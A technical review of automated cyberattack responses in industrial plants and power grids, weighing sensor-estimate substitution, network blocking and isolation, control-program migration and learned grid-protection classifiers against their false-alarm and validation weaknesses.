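The highest pressure was 2,779 kPa according to the paper's text and 2,794 kPa according to its table, both more than 200 kPa below the limit. A mistaken substitution was therefore tolerable in this reactor, unlike the tank detector's mistaken closure of the feed valve during a start-up.

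The zero in the first row is also strong but limited evidence. The runs total 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years. Seeing no false alarms in that time is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.66 a year. The limit for the tank was 1.7 a year.

But the simulated plant spent all that time near its normal operating point, where the linear model is most accurate. The false alarms at the lower thresholds came from ordinary variation, so the estimates that replaced good readings were also good. In a real plant, many false alarms happen because something has changed and the model no longer fits. The software would then replace a correct reading with an estimate from the model whose error set off the alarm. The 2011 test does not cover this case, which I think is the most important one for any detector that substitutes its own predictions. The table also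 omits how long each substitution lasted, and a wrong estimate does more harm the longer it stays in use.

Cárdenas and colleagues proposed using the estimate as a temporary measure until a person investigates, and judged that this reactor would allow a couple of hours for that.

### How long an estimate stays usable

A simple calculation shows why the permissible time varies so much between processes. Let e be the gap between the real pressure and the estimate, and suppose that

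e(k+1) = a e(k) + d

where d is a disturbance missing from the model, such as a slight change in the feed gas, and a describes how the process treats an existing error. The controller holds the estimate at 2,700 kPa, so the real pressure is 2,700 + e, and the reactor reaches its limit when e is 300. Take d as 1 kPa a step.

If a is 0.9, the process damps the error and the gap never exceeds 10 kPa. If a is 1, the gap grows by 1 kPa a step and uses up the margin in 300 steps. If a is 1.05, the process amplifies the error and the margin is gone in 57 steps. These figures are invented, but the last case is realistic. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes the full Tennessee Eastman process as open-loop unstable, meaning it moves away from its operating point unless sensor feedback holds it there.

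The full process also fails much faster. In *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013) falsified the readings of 16 of its sensors, one at a time, with values from the top and bottom of each sensor's ordinary range. Of the 32 attacks, 24 ended in a shutdown, nine of them in under two hours. A falsely high reactor temperature reading caused a shutdown in about 20 minutes. They didn't test a detector, but a detector that needed two hours would have been too late for those nine attacks. They also describe the full model as highly nonlinear, so a linear approximation would become inaccurate sooner as the plant moved away from its starting point.

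*RISK*, the source of the colliding-robots example, searches for attacks that use up a plant's room to recover before the alarm sounds. With two published detectors, the plant was already past recovery in 72 and 80 per cent of the attacks they caught. The search targets this weakness, so these shares probably overstate how common it is among attacks in general. In 170 of the 392 confirmed scenarios, the recovery procedure was itself unsafe. In one, operators responded to an overheating reactor by increasing the coolant and venting gas to a neutralising scrubber. The attacker had already strained the plant so much that the extra gas could overload the scrubber and escape untreated. A substituted pressure estimate could cause similar trouble if it arrived late and made the controller throw the purge valve open, though the simplified reactor has no equipment after that valve to overload.

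The plant may also change state while the estimate is in use. The model receives the operator's valve commands, so it can follow a modest change in production, but it receives no information about a fouled pipe or a different feed gas. The detector may be slow to adjust too. *Detection-Control Games under Hidden Modes* (2026) simulated a detector that receives no signal when its system switches between two modes. The more confident the detector had become about the old mode, the more evidence it needed to recognise the new one. Tight control lengthened the delay by suppressing the deviations that would have revealed the switch.

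### When to restore the real reading

The 2011 rule uses the estimate whenever the score is above the threshold and the sensor otherwise. The paper gives no separate rule for restoring a sensor, and this one works badly if taken literally. An attack that halved the pressure reading for 20 hours would push the score to about 269,000. Afterwards, even perfect readings could lower it by only 4.1 a step, so the controller would stay on the estimate for almost nine months. But after a false alarm that barely crossed the threshold, a single good reading might restore the sensor, and noise could then switch the controller back to the estimate.

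Resetting or capping the score would fix the nine-month delay, but it would also help an attacker who pauses until the software trusts the sensor again. The controller in *Learn-to-Respond* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the same weakness, because it resumes using the observed values once the detector no longer finds an attack. An abrupt return to the sensor reading can also jolt the process if the estimate and the reading have drifted apart.

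It would be safer to have someone check the sensor first, ideally against a gauge on separate wiring, and then move gradually from the estimate to the reading. That takes time, and the person has to know what to check. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) studies the choice between checking first and acting immediately on the full Tennessee Eastman simulator, with equipment faults instead of attacks. A group of readings freezes because either a network link or the module that digitises the signals has failed. The controller continues on the frozen values, which are about the crudest estimate possible. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the fault correctly 97 per cent of the time.

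Stopping to gather evidence was the best choice in 15.5 per cent of these ambiguous decisions under the ordinary mix of faults, and in 33.1 per cent in a harder set of cases with no backup channel. Where a backup channel existed, the defender could switch to it in about a minute and get real readings only 36 seconds late. If a plant can afford such a channel, it seems a much better substitute than a model. An attacker, unlike a broken link, could forge the evidence, but Mohammadi Ruzbahani excludes that possibility.

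### Learned estimators in the same role

Later designs replace the linear model with one learned from data, which suits plants whose equations nobody has written down. General Electric (GE) developed the idea for power stations. Its patent *Using virtual sensors to accommodate industrial asset control systems during cyber attacks* describes a "virtual sensor" that estimates the attacked readings from those not under attack. The 2011 model used commands alone. The virtual sensor's estimates should stay accurate for longer, because fresh readings from unaffected sensors can correct them as the plant changes.

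GE tested the approach on a gas turbine of more than 500 megawatts, running at full speed and full load on a test stand (Holzhauer, 2020, *Physical Domain Approaches to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks Associated with Control Systems*). The team added false offsets to three critical sensors, and the system detected, located and neutralised the attack. This is better evidence than a simulation, but Holzhauer's slides contain no detection delays, estimation errors or false-alarm rates, and a turbine at steady full load is the easy case. Holzhauer lists changes of operating mode and reconfiguration time among the remaining challenges, and proposes further research on conditions outside the training data.

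GE Research's *Cyber Physical Protection for Natural Gas Compression* reports a successful demonstration at a working compressor station in New York State. According to its summary, the algorithms detected and located an attack and could "potentially neutralize" it, so it's unclear whether they overrode any signals there.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the controller during an attack. One neural network estimates the compromised readings, starting from data logged before the attack began. A second uses those estimates and the intact sensors' readings to generate commands that steer the system back to a target state. They tested the method in simulators and on a four-wheeled vehicle. Estimation error still builds up without the real sensor, which is one reason they want recovery to be fast. The method also relies on the detector to identify which sensors are compromised and when the attack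 started. If the detector puts the start too late, the data used to begin the estimates will include false readings.

This kind of contamination is the main new risk that learned estimators bring. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) presents a method that removes attacked data before it reaches an estimator, but warns that an attack might leak through and affect the predictions the protection depends on. Ordinary faults can do the same. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tested learned virtual sensors against common sensor failures on nine datasets from six fields, and the ranking of the models shifted substantially, so good results on one process are weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

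Researchers have continued to automate the response regardless. *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (2025) treats the difference between the predicted and received readings as an estimate of the attacker's signal, and adjusts the control commands in real time to cancel it. If the prediction is wrong and the sensor is right, this method would adjust the commands to counter an attack that does not exist. *Chameleon* (2026) replaces software rather than sensor readings. When it detects an attack on one component of a control program, it disables that component and runs a model trained to imitate it.

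Another option is to stop using a suspect sensor. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running probability that each sensor is compromised and disables the suspect ones, so the controller uses only the rest. When the evidence about a sensor is inconclusive, the method probes for more. Enough uncompromised sensors must remain for the controller to determine the state of the plant.

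A physical check can help establish whether the model or the sensor is wrong. *BALLAST* (2026) pairs a neural-network model of a plant's tanks with a mass balance, the rule that the volume in a tank must change by the inflow minus the outflow. If the readings disagree with the network but satisfy the mass balance, the software treats the network as faulty. If the readings and the network agree but the mass balance fails, the software treats the sensors as manipulated in a way that the network's predictions also reflect. The first rule covers a case missing from the 2011 test, in which a bad model's estimate replaces a good sensor's reading, but it fails if an attacker alters the readings and the command logs together so that the volumes still add up.

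## Blocking and isolating devices on a plant network

A false reading or command usually reaches its target as a network message, so a detector can also protect the process by having the network block that message. Blocking requires a place in the network to drop or redirect traffic, but no model of the process. However, a mistaken block leaves the controller with no information, rather than the bad information it would get from a wrong estimate.

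### Inline prevention and copied traffic

A passive detector reads copies of network packets (small units of data), which a switch sends to a spare port while the originals travel on as before. If the detector crashes, production continues, but by the time the detector raises an alarm, the original packets have already arrived.

An intrusion prevention system sits inline, meaning that traffic must pass through it. The software inspects each packet that enters one port and forwards it through another only if it passes. The system can therefore stop the message that triggers an alarm, but it delays every other message and adds a component whose failure can cut the link. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, warns that "simply blocking suspicious traffic may cause more harm than the suspected attack itself".

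A system can block traffic more selectively if it reads more of each packet. A basic packet filter checks addresses and port numbers, so it can only allow or forbid a connection between two devices. Deep packet inspection also reads the industrial command inside the packet. According to Process Online's *Understanding firewall technology for industrial cybersecurity*, a firewall that does this can admit only certain types of control message. It might, for example, let a workstation read values from a PLC but not write to it.

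Deep inspection needs more computing power and can delay a control loop. OT Security Notes' *Industrial Firewalls* (2026) lists real-time performance, protocol support and high availability among the demands that distinguish plant firewalls from office ones. Bechtel, Müller and colleagues consider the delays from central firewalls unacceptable for real-time applications. They propose spreading the filtering rules across the plant's switches, which can already apply simple access lists.

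Learned detectors are hard to place in the traffic path because many need a minute of data, and no plant can hold a valve command that long. A fixed rule can judge a single packet almost instantly. A learned detector must either judge each packet separately, which loses most of the patterns over time, or let the traffic through and block the sender afterwards. In the second case, the malicious command still arrives, and the block may stop the legitimate command that would have corrected it.

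A detector that reads a copy of network traffic can have as much authority as an inline one. It cannot drop packets itself, but it can instruct a firewall or switch to drop later ones.

### What a blocked message does to the process

Lamberts and colleagues describe a minimal plant in which a PLC requests a measurement from a sensor and then sends a command to an actuator. The messages use Modbus TCP, a common industrial protocol. Suppose the solvent tank from the STPA-Sec example works this way, with its level sensor and feed valve on the network and a PLC repeating the cycle every second.

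If a firewall drops one write command to the valve, the valve stays where it was. This hardly matters if the PLC sends a fresh command a second later, because even with the valve fully open the level rises by less than 0.1 percentage points in that second. But an operator sends an order to close the valve only once. If the firewall drops that order while the valve is fully open, the tank overflows eight minutes later unless someone notices or the SIS intervenes.

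A firewall that silently drops one Modbus TCP write can stop every command on that connection, which amounts to a brief isolation. TCP delivers data in order, so the receiving device cannot use anything sent after the missing packet until that packet gets through. The sender transmits it again, but a detector that flagged the original will probably flag the copy too. After repeated failures the connection breaks, and the PLC has to open a new one.

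A dropped sensor poll leaves the PLC without a current level. Many controllers keep using the last value they received. The simulated reactor's controller did this for 20 hours without harm, but doing the same on the tank might cause harm. Industrial controllers commonly add up the error over time to remove small, persistent differences from the set point. If the last reading was 59 per cent and the set point is 60, the frozen one-point error never shrinks, so the controller keeps opening the feed valve however high the real level climbs. If the last reading was 61 per cent, the controller gradually closes the valve until the pump runs dry.

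Engineers can program a PLC to treat a loss of communication as a fault and move a valve to a preset position, but no single position is always safe.

Quarantining an operator screen leaves the PLC running on its last set point, and in steady production nothing may go wrong for hours. But during a start-up, the operator may be sending each step by hand, and the quarantine can leave the sequence half finished. The effect also depends on how many screens remain. In the emulated plant that Le and Stadler used, any of three supervisory computers can monitor and control both water tanks, so quarantining one has little effect, but quarantining all three would leave the PLCs running without supervision.

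An attacker who can forge a screen's network address may be able to get that screen quarantined by sending suspicious traffic. A fixed rule against isolating the last working screen, regardless of the detector's score, would limit the damage.

### Rewriting network paths

In an ordinary network, each switch determines where to send packets. Software-defined networking (SDN) moves those decisions to a central program, the network controller. Each switch keeps a flow table, whose entries pair a description of some packets, such as "from this address", with an action, such as "send through port 3". The network controller can change these entries while the plant is running, and other software can request changes. A detector can therefore cut off a device or redirect its traffic by sending the network controller a short request.

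*Virtual incident response functions in control systems* (Piedrahita, Gaur and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype that uses SDN to respond automatically to attacks on sensors and controllers. Its response to a false sensor is similar to that in the 2011 reactor study led by Cárdenas, who was also a co-author of this paper. The network removes the compromised sensor and reroutes the traffic to a virtual sensor. If the attacker has compromised a controller, the network switches to a redundant one. These substitutions keep the control loop working, whereas isolating the device alone would break it.

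The prototype simulated a water-purification plant, and its detectors compared process values with the plant's expected physical behaviour. They read those values from a database inside the simulation, which a real plant doesn't have. The detectors were also on the same network as the devices they protected, so an attacker on that network might have been able to reach them too.

Salazar and Cardenas corrected both weaknesses in *Enhancing the Resiliency of Cyber-Physical Systems with Software-Defined Networks* (2019). Their version of the simulated plant has three PLCs and two tanks. The detector runs on a separate machine, extracts the process values from copied packets and cannot send packets to the plant's devices. It still has authority because it can send requests to the network controller to rewrite the flow tables.

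They used this authority to divert an attacker to a honeypot, a decoy network with simulated copies of the plant's devices. In each of 100 tests, a client exchanged packets with a real service for 15 seconds before the network moved it to the decoy. The client then typically lost contact for around 25 seconds. The decoy had the same IP address as the real device but a different hardware address, and the client kept addressing packets to the old hardware address until it looked up the new one.

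Salazar and Cardenas had the switches rewrite the hardware address in each packet rather than give the decoy and the plant device the same address. A shared address would have been dangerous because the network controller indexes devices by address, so it could have sent legitimate traffic to the decoy and decoy traffic to the plant. With the addresses rewritten, at most one packet was lost during the move.

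A plant's own traffic might not switch over so smoothly. The test service used UDP, a protocol without connections, because reconnection time could have affected the measurements. Modbus TCP uses connections, and a device moved to a different machine mid-connection would normally have to reconnect. The tests timed a simple exchange of timestamps and did not measure how the interruption affected the tanks. With the feed valve fully open, the level in the solvent tank would rise by about two percentage points during 25 seconds without control. That interruption would be too long for a loop that corrects a fast machine every few milliseconds.

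Salazar and Cardenas did not study the detector's accuracy, but a false alarm would be particularly harmful in this design. The network redirects the flagged device's traffic to the decoy. If the device is a healthy PLC, its commands go to a simulated valve and its readings come from a simulated tank, while nothing regulates the real tank. A wrongly diverted operator screen could show a healthy simulated plant instead of the real one. Ordinary isolation tends to produce a communication error, whereas a smooth diversion hides the problem from the operator as well as from an attacker.

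*Automated Incident Response for Industrial Control Systems Leveraging Software-defined Networking* describes a more cautious design. Engineers classify the plant's devices and links in advance, and fixed rules restrict the automatic responses available for each class. Such rules could let the detector isolate a contractor's laptop but only raise an alert about a PLC. The limit holds even when the detector is badly wrong, as long as someone keeps the classification up to date. For instance, a laptop may temporarily become part of the control system while engineers use it to commission a new machine.

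### Moving control programs to healthy devices

Isolating a compromised PLC protects its neighbours but may leave its part of the process without control. In *Self-reconfiguration of industrial control systems as a response to cyberattacks*, Vaudey, Delaval and colleagues (2024) address this by moving the PLC's programs to healthy devices. The abstract of a doctoral thesis on this method at LIG, a Grenoble computing laboratory, describes the sequence (*Reconfiguration des systèmes de contrôle industriels en réaction aux cyberattaques*, 2025). When a detector reports a compromised device, the system isolates that device and searches for another to run each of its programs. Backup managers transfer the programs' working state, and the system rewrites the firewall rules to permit the new data flows.

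The working state matters because a control program may be halfway through a timed step or a batch when the device is isolated. If the program restarted from the beginning, it could repeat a valve movement or add an ingredient twice. The firewall change is also necessary because sensor readings that used to go to one PLC now have to reach another, and the old rules would probably drop them.

Vaudey and colleagues treat the choice of where to move programs as a constraint problem. Their model follows IEC 62443, a series of industrial security standards that divides a plant into zones linked by controlled conduits. The constraints are the capacity of each device, the need for some programs to communicate with one another, and the security requirements of each zone. A solver looks for an arrangement that satisfies them and keeps as much of the plant available as possible.

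Suppose PLC A runs a coolant loop that needs three units of memory and a packaging counter that needs two. PLC B has three units free and PLC C has one. If an attacker compromises A, the coolant loop can move to B, but the counter has to stop. If the attacker then compromises B, the coolant loop must stop too, unless C can make room by dropping something less important. A later version of *Self-reconfiguration of industrial control systems as a response to cyberattacks* measures resilience by counting the devices attacked before a critical application must stop.

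The physical test used a Fischertechnik training factory, a small model plant run by real industrial controllers. According to the LIG abstract, reconfiguration there was fast enough to keep the system under control as devices were compromised, though the abstract gives no time in seconds. The researchers generated artificial models of larger plants, and on the largest the solver was too slow to respond in real time.

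They therefore also tried solving the problem in advance and using approximate methods that finish in a fixed time. Solving in advance works well for single failures, but the number of plans grows quickly when several devices can fail together. A plant with 50 controllers needs 50 plans to cover the loss of any one device, 1,225 to cover every pair and 19,600 to cover every group of three. An approximate method can finish in time, but it may stop a program that a full search would have kept running.

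A single false alarm should do less harm here than under plain isolation, since the healthy PLC's programs resume on other devices after an interruption. Many false alarms at once could still stop the plant. When normal operation drifts from the training data, a detector may flag several healthy devices together, and their programs would crowd onto the few that remain. A cap on automatic migrations would prevent this, but it would also limit the response to a real attack on several devices.

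The method also depends on the wiring. If a valve connects directly to the isolated PLC, the attacker's program on that PLC can still move the valve, and a replacement controller elsewhere on the network has no way to take over.

### Products and official advice

Automatic blocking for industrial networks is already on sale. Drives and Controls' *MOXA Next-Generation LAN Firewalls*, a trade listing, gives the vendor's claims for Moxa's EDF-G1002-BP series, including intrusion prevention, deep inspection of industrial protocols, a 30-second start-up time and a "LAN bypass" for fault tolerance. Such a bypass typically joins the firewall's two ports when the unit fails, so the plant stays connected but its traffic passes without inspection. On a control network, this is usually the better way for a firewall to fail, because an attack during the outage is much less likely than harm from losing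 the link.

These claims don't establish how much authority the firewall has after installation. That depends on which blocks are active by default, which need a person's approval, and which devices are exempt. The claims also don't show that anyone sells a learned detector with the same authority, because intrusion prevention often relies on signatures, which are fixed patterns that identify known malicious traffic.

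*Network Intrusion Prevention* (2019) describes signature-based intrusion prevention. It is entry M0931 in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, and was last revised in September 2026. MITRE recommends blocking at network boundaries and states that prevention must not disrupt communications responsible for real-time control or safety. The listed uses include stopping port scans, malicious email attachments and transfers of attack tools. For some traffic to outside servers, MITRE recommends blocking only "where operationally safe".

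Many automatic actions are still possible at the edge of the plant. A firewall could block an unfamiliar computer from sending files to an engineering workstation without affecting any control loop. It should not interrupt a PLC's polls of a level sensor. A write command from an operator's workstation is harder to classify, because it may cross a network boundary and still be essential to control.

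Stouffer and colleagues set a broader rule against any security measure that impairs safety. Their guide also adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to OT systems of low, moderate and high impact. MITRE links M0931 to that catalogue's control SI-4, which mainly covers monitoring, so a plant could follow much of this advice without letting a detector block anything. Le and Stadler note that OT guidelines generally leave the response to human operators.

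To respect these limits, a plant could set a fixed exemption that makes the firewall refuse any request from the learned detector to block listed control or safety traffic. Training the detector to avoid such blocks would be a weaker safeguard, because it may encounter traffic unlike its training data. But the exemption also stops the detector from blocking an attacker who sends a dangerous command in a well-formed control message, and attackers often most need the traffic that is most dangerous to block.

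### Learned detectors outside their test data

As M0931 acknowledges, attackers can change their tools until existing signatures no longer match. Mälardalen University's *Teaching factories to fight back* (2025) argues for machine learning on the grounds that firewalls and rule-based detectors cannot keep pace with unknown attacks. The article describes five years of research by Dehlaghi Ghadim on making learned detectors usable in industry. It identifies scarce realistic data, costly testbeds and high false-alarm rates as the main obstacles.

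Published results offer limited help in choosing a detector for a particular plant. The 609 papers that Lamberts and colleagues surveyed used an average of 1.3 datasets each. Researchers more often built their own dataset than used a public one, and commonly didn't publish what they built. A detector that succeeds on one dataset may therefore have learned patterns specific to one testbed.

The gas-pipeline experiment by Wolsing and colleagues shows that inline blocking would be demanding even on familiar data. The full recording contains 274,628 samples, about 22 per cent of them attacks. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught nearly 99 per cent of attack samples with full training, and 99.8 per cent of its alerts were correct. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, caught 92.4 per cent, and 88.5 per cent of its alerts were correct.

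By these figures, the random forest wrongly flagged roughly one normal sample in 1,800, and the support vector machine about one in 30. If each classified ten normal packets a second in the traffic path, the random forest would drop about 20 legitimate packets an hour, and the support vector machine about 1,200. Either could repeatedly break a Modbus TCP connection. In a plant where attacks are rare, nearly all the dropped packets would be legitimate, for the same base-rate reason as the tank's false trips.

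Performance in a real plant would probably be worse. Like the original studies, Wolsing and colleagues split the recording at random, so the training and test samples came from the same miniature pipeline and included the same types of attack. They report that experimental deployments have failed to match the promising results from artificial settings. Some effects of ageing equipment and drifting operations appear only in a working plant. Models also transfer poorly between plants, so a model has to be trained for each site.

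The results for individual attacks suggest that a learned detector adds least to a fixed rule when an attack uses an unusual command. The random forest needed only about three examples to recognise an attack that cleared a device's stored values, probably because it had learned that the attack used a Modbus command code absent from normal traffic. Wolsing and colleagues point out that a simple rule should also detect this attack easily. A firewall could enforce such a rule without any training. However, both classifiers needed more examples to keep improving at detecting an attack that falsified sensor readings. Messages in this attack can look like ordinary control traffic, so a fixed rule is of little use against them, and blocking legitimate messages by mistake would remove readings that the PLC needs.

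## Learned classifiers that trigger grid protection

Automatic systems have long had the authority to disconnect power stations and customers from electric grids. The most familiar is the protective relay, which measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. A special protection scheme, also called a remedial action scheme, covers a wider area. When it detects a predefined grid condition, it takes a predefined corrective action, such as tripping a generator, switching a line or cutting off some customers (load shedding).

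Suppose two lines carry power from a station to a city, and neither can carry the station's full output alone without overloading. A special protection scheme could trip one of the station's generators as soon as a line fails. According to *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)* (Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), reliability guidance for western North America gives such schemes four elements. In this example, the arming criterion is high output from the station, the initiating condition is the loss of a line, the action is the generator trip, and the time requirement is set by how long the remaining line can withstand the overload.

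Engineers choose these pairs by simulating outages in advance, so a scheme can act very quickly, but only in situations they foresaw. One earlier project used machine learning to update the coefficients of an existing scheme as grid conditions changed, but engineers still designed the scheme. HARMONIE, a project of Sandia National Laboratories and Texas A&M University, proposed a larger role for learning, in which a neural network would help inform the response by identifying the type of disturbance, including attacks that match no predefined condition. The team meant this to supplement the existing playbooks.

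### How HARMONIE labels a disturbance

HARMONIE's classifier uses voltage, current and frequency readings from measurement units on the grid, along with a network monitor's counts of the packets each computer sends to every other computer. The software averages both over one-second windows that start half a second apart, which gives 64 snapshots covering 32 seconds. From these snapshots, a transformer, a type of neural network that relates every item in a sequence to the others, estimates the probability that a cyber disturbance occurred at any point in the 32 seconds and, separately, the probability that a physical one did. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to each probability gives four possible labels: normal, cyber, physical and combined.

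The team tested the design on a standard model grid with nine buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. A real-time simulator ran the grid, and an emulated communication network carried its data and commands.

| Disturbance | What happened | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A flood of junk traffic slowed messages | Firewall blocked the attacker | Message delays returned to nearly normal |
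| Physical | Loss of a generator and a line overloaded two other lines | Load shedding at two buses | Overloads cleared |
| Combined | A flood interrupted the load-shedding commands after the same losses | Firewall block, then load shedding | Commands got through and relieved the grid |

The combined case is the best argument for using both kinds of data, because a conventional scheme could correctly order load shedding and still fail if the order never arrived.

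The classifier labelled all three disturbances correctly, and each response worked. But Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues don't report the time between label and action, and they leave to further research how best to connect the predictions to an automated scheme. They also barely explored how the label should determine whether a response is fast or cautious. The tests are therefore better evidence that the separate parts work than that a classifier can control grid protection.

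### What perfect validation accuracy shows

The classifier made no errors on the 120 windows used to validate it. The team had trained it on another 480 windows from the same emulated grid. Of the 600 windows, 444 were normal, 58 had a cyber disturbance, 60 had a physical one and 38 had both.

However, only about 89 of the validation windows were normal. If those windows were independent, zero false alarms is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.3 per cent. A day contains 2,700 separate 32-second windows, so a rate of 3.3 per cent would mean about 90 false alarms a day. The tank detector in the STPA-Sec example had to produce fewer than two a year.

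The windows were probably not independent either. Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues ran each simulation only once and, as in the gas-pipeline tests, split the data at random, so pieces of the same run could end up in both the training and validation data. They warn against over-interpreting the result because the dataset was small, the simulations were not repeated and there was no independent test set.

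An earlier experiment from the project avoided this overlap by keeping all the windows from one scenario together, so that each test used runs that were not in the training data. In *Deep Learning Architecture for Processing Cyber-Physical Data in the Electric Grid*, Calzada, Hossain-McKenzie and Mao used 50 two-minute scenarios on the nine-bus grid to compare a standard transformer, a variant that shuffles data across the window, a graph neural network (which passes information along the connections between devices), and a combination.

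| Model | Cyber MCC | Cyber AUC | Physical MCC | Physical AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Shuffled transformer | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Graph neural network | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Graph network and shuffled transformer | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, summarizes a confusion matrix as a single number, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for chance. A hypothetical classifier that caught 130 of 200 disturbed windows and wrongly flagged 66 of 800 normal ones would have an MCC of 0.57, the same as the standard transformer's for physical disturbances. Sixty-six false alarms in 800 normal windows would be intolerable in a system that could shed load.

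The drop from perfect scores doesn't measure the effect of the overlap alone, because the disturbances also differed. The 50 scenarios included forged commands, delayed messages and short circuits, whereas the later test had only traffic floods and line outages. Under either explanation, the perfect scores came from an easier test.

The amount of training data also heavily affected performance. In *Adaptive, Cyber-Physical Special Protection Schemes to Defend the Electric Grid*, Hossain-McKenzie, Calzada and colleagues report that an earlier model had an AUC of 0.95 for cyber disturbances when trained on 900 windows, but 0.52, close to chance, when trained on 100. Because real attacks are so scarce, the training windows have to come from emulation.

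While training the network, the team altered many samples, some in ways designed to mislead it. On the altered samples, the network missed about a quarter of the disturbances and wrongly flagged 6 to 9 per cent of undisturbed samples. Some alterations were cruder than a real attacker would make, so these figures do not predict how the network would perform under a real attack, but they suggest that its perfect score depended on clean data.

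The network also gave a probability of 1.0 for every inference in the validation set, so this score can't distinguish a strong case for acting from a weak one.

### Pairing triggers with corrective actions

The project developed autoRAS, software that automatically generates pairs of triggering conditions and corrective actions, because a label of "physical" does not specify which customers to cut off. Engineers normally create these pairs by hand, through repeated simulations.

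The version adapted for HARMONIE starts from a year of hourly demand on the nine-bus grid. For each hour, the software simulates the loss of one or two components, such as a generator or a line. It keeps the cases that overload a line and groups those with similar overloads. A support vector machine then helps match each group to one action, such as dropping generation, shedding load or switching a line.

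A person then entered the suggested actions into a power simulator to check them, and some failed. The first version ignored reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage without doing useful work, so lines stayed overloaded after the actions were applied. Including reactive power gave better actions, but some overloads remained. The learned grouping also worked only for the loss of a single component. The nine-bus experiment involved the loss of both a generator and a line, and Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues say autoRAS calculated the load shedding for it, so it is unclear which version of autoRAS they used.

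Even if the classifier were always right, an error in the playbook could pair a correct label with the wrong load shedding, which would disconnect customers and leave the line overloaded. Engineers can catch such errors if autoRAS only proposes pairs for the playbook, because they have time to simulate each one. That check would be much harder if the software created pairs during an emergency.

### Voting when a relay may be compromised

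Relays carry out many grid protection actions, and an attacker who controls one can open a breaker needlessly or keep it closed during a fault. Grid operators already use voting schemes to guard against ordinary relay failures. In a two-out-of-three scheme, the breaker opens only if at least two of the three relays send a trip signal.

If each relay has a 2 per cent chance of failure, a group of three that fails when any two relays fail has about a 0.0012 chance of failing, or one in 845. Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues give 0.0004, which is the probability for one particular pair (0.02 × 0.02), but any of three pairs can fail. Both figures assume that relays fail independently, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one relay can probably use it on identical models.

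HARMONIE's voting scheme spreads the decision across a group of relays that communicate over the network. It is meant to survive Byzantine faults, in which a device may behave arbitrarily, for example by sending false values. Jacobs, Summers and colleagues, in *Next-Generation Relay Voting Scheme Design Leveraging Consensus Algorithms*, describe the steps for load shedding after a drop in frequency, which is a sign that demand exceeds generation:

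1. A relay detects the low frequency and asks the others to vote.
2. Every relay calculates how much load to shed.
3. Each sends its result to all the others.
4. The relay that controls the load waits for f + 1 replies, where f is the number of faulty relays the group must tolerate, and acts on the majority result.

A group of 2f + 1 relays is the minimum in HARMONIE. With three relays, one false vote cannot outweigh two honest ones.

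Before voting, the relays also average their measurements so that they share an estimate of the grid's state. Repeated averaging takes time. In one simulation, Jacobs and colleagues gave each new measurement a weight of 5 per cent and the previous average 95 per cent. With those weights, the average takes 14 rounds to reflect half of a sudden change.

In the final nine-bus work, each relay compared the others' reported averages with its own and temporarily excluded any relay whose average differed by more than 10 per cent. The group detected a relay that misreported its value and continued without it. This check would miss an attacker who stayed within 10 per cent. Accurate readings can also differ widely, because only some relays sit next to a load. The team planned a further trial of voting during a traffic flood but ran out of time.

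The classifier could also affect the vote, because the HARMONIE design lets the system give a relay zero weight if it shows signs of compromise by an attacker. If one of three relays is compromised and a false alarm excludes a healthy one, the two remaining relays have one vote each, and the healthy relay cannot outvote the compromised one. A cap on exclusions, like the one on migrating control programs, would reduce this risk.

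*Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, by Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues, describes a faster voting system that keeps learned detection out of the trip decision. Conventional protocols for tolerating Byzantine faults make the devices agree on the full order of commands, which takes 3f + 2k + 1 devices to tolerate f compromised ones while up to k others restart to clear out intruders. But a breaker's state depends only on the latest command, so Bommareddy and colleagues dropped the agreement on order and reduced the requirement to 2f + k + 1. To tolerate one compromised relay while another restarts, a substation needs four relays instead of six, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. A learned detector monitors the substation network but only alerts people to suspicious traffic.

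If all the relays receive the same false measurement, they can vote unanimously for the wrong action, and adding more relays does not prevent this. Bommareddy and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker cannot alter the measurements.

### Isolating Substation 4

HARMONIE's network response reroutes data around a suspect substation. It relies on a state estimator, a program that calculates the grid condition that best fits all the measurements. The residual is the gap between a measurement and the estimate, and a large one suggests bad data. The routing algorithm converts the residuals into weights on the communication links, adds the links' delays, and finds the routes with the lowest total that stay within each link's capacity. Implausible data from a substation raises the weight of routes through it, so traffic moves to other routes.

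The team tried this on a larger model grid with 39 buses. An emulated attacker altered data from Substation 4 by amounts small enough to pass the usual check for bad data. The changes had no major effect on the power system, and the team treated the attack as an intruder's test of its own capabilities.

The state estimator was supposed to detect the attack, but the team couldn't get it working with the real-time simulator in time. They instead "whitecarded" the detection, a term from emergency exercises that means assuming a step has happened. The routing algorithm then isolated Substation 4 and rerouted the remaining traffic. The team never ran HARMONIE's neural network on the data from this attack.

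The isolation of Substation 4 is therefore evidence that the response works when the correct target is already known. It does not measure how often the system would choose the wrong target. Isolating a healthy substation would be harmful here, because the test grid had only eight measurement units for its 39 buses, and losing even one could make the estimate of the whole grid noticeably worse.

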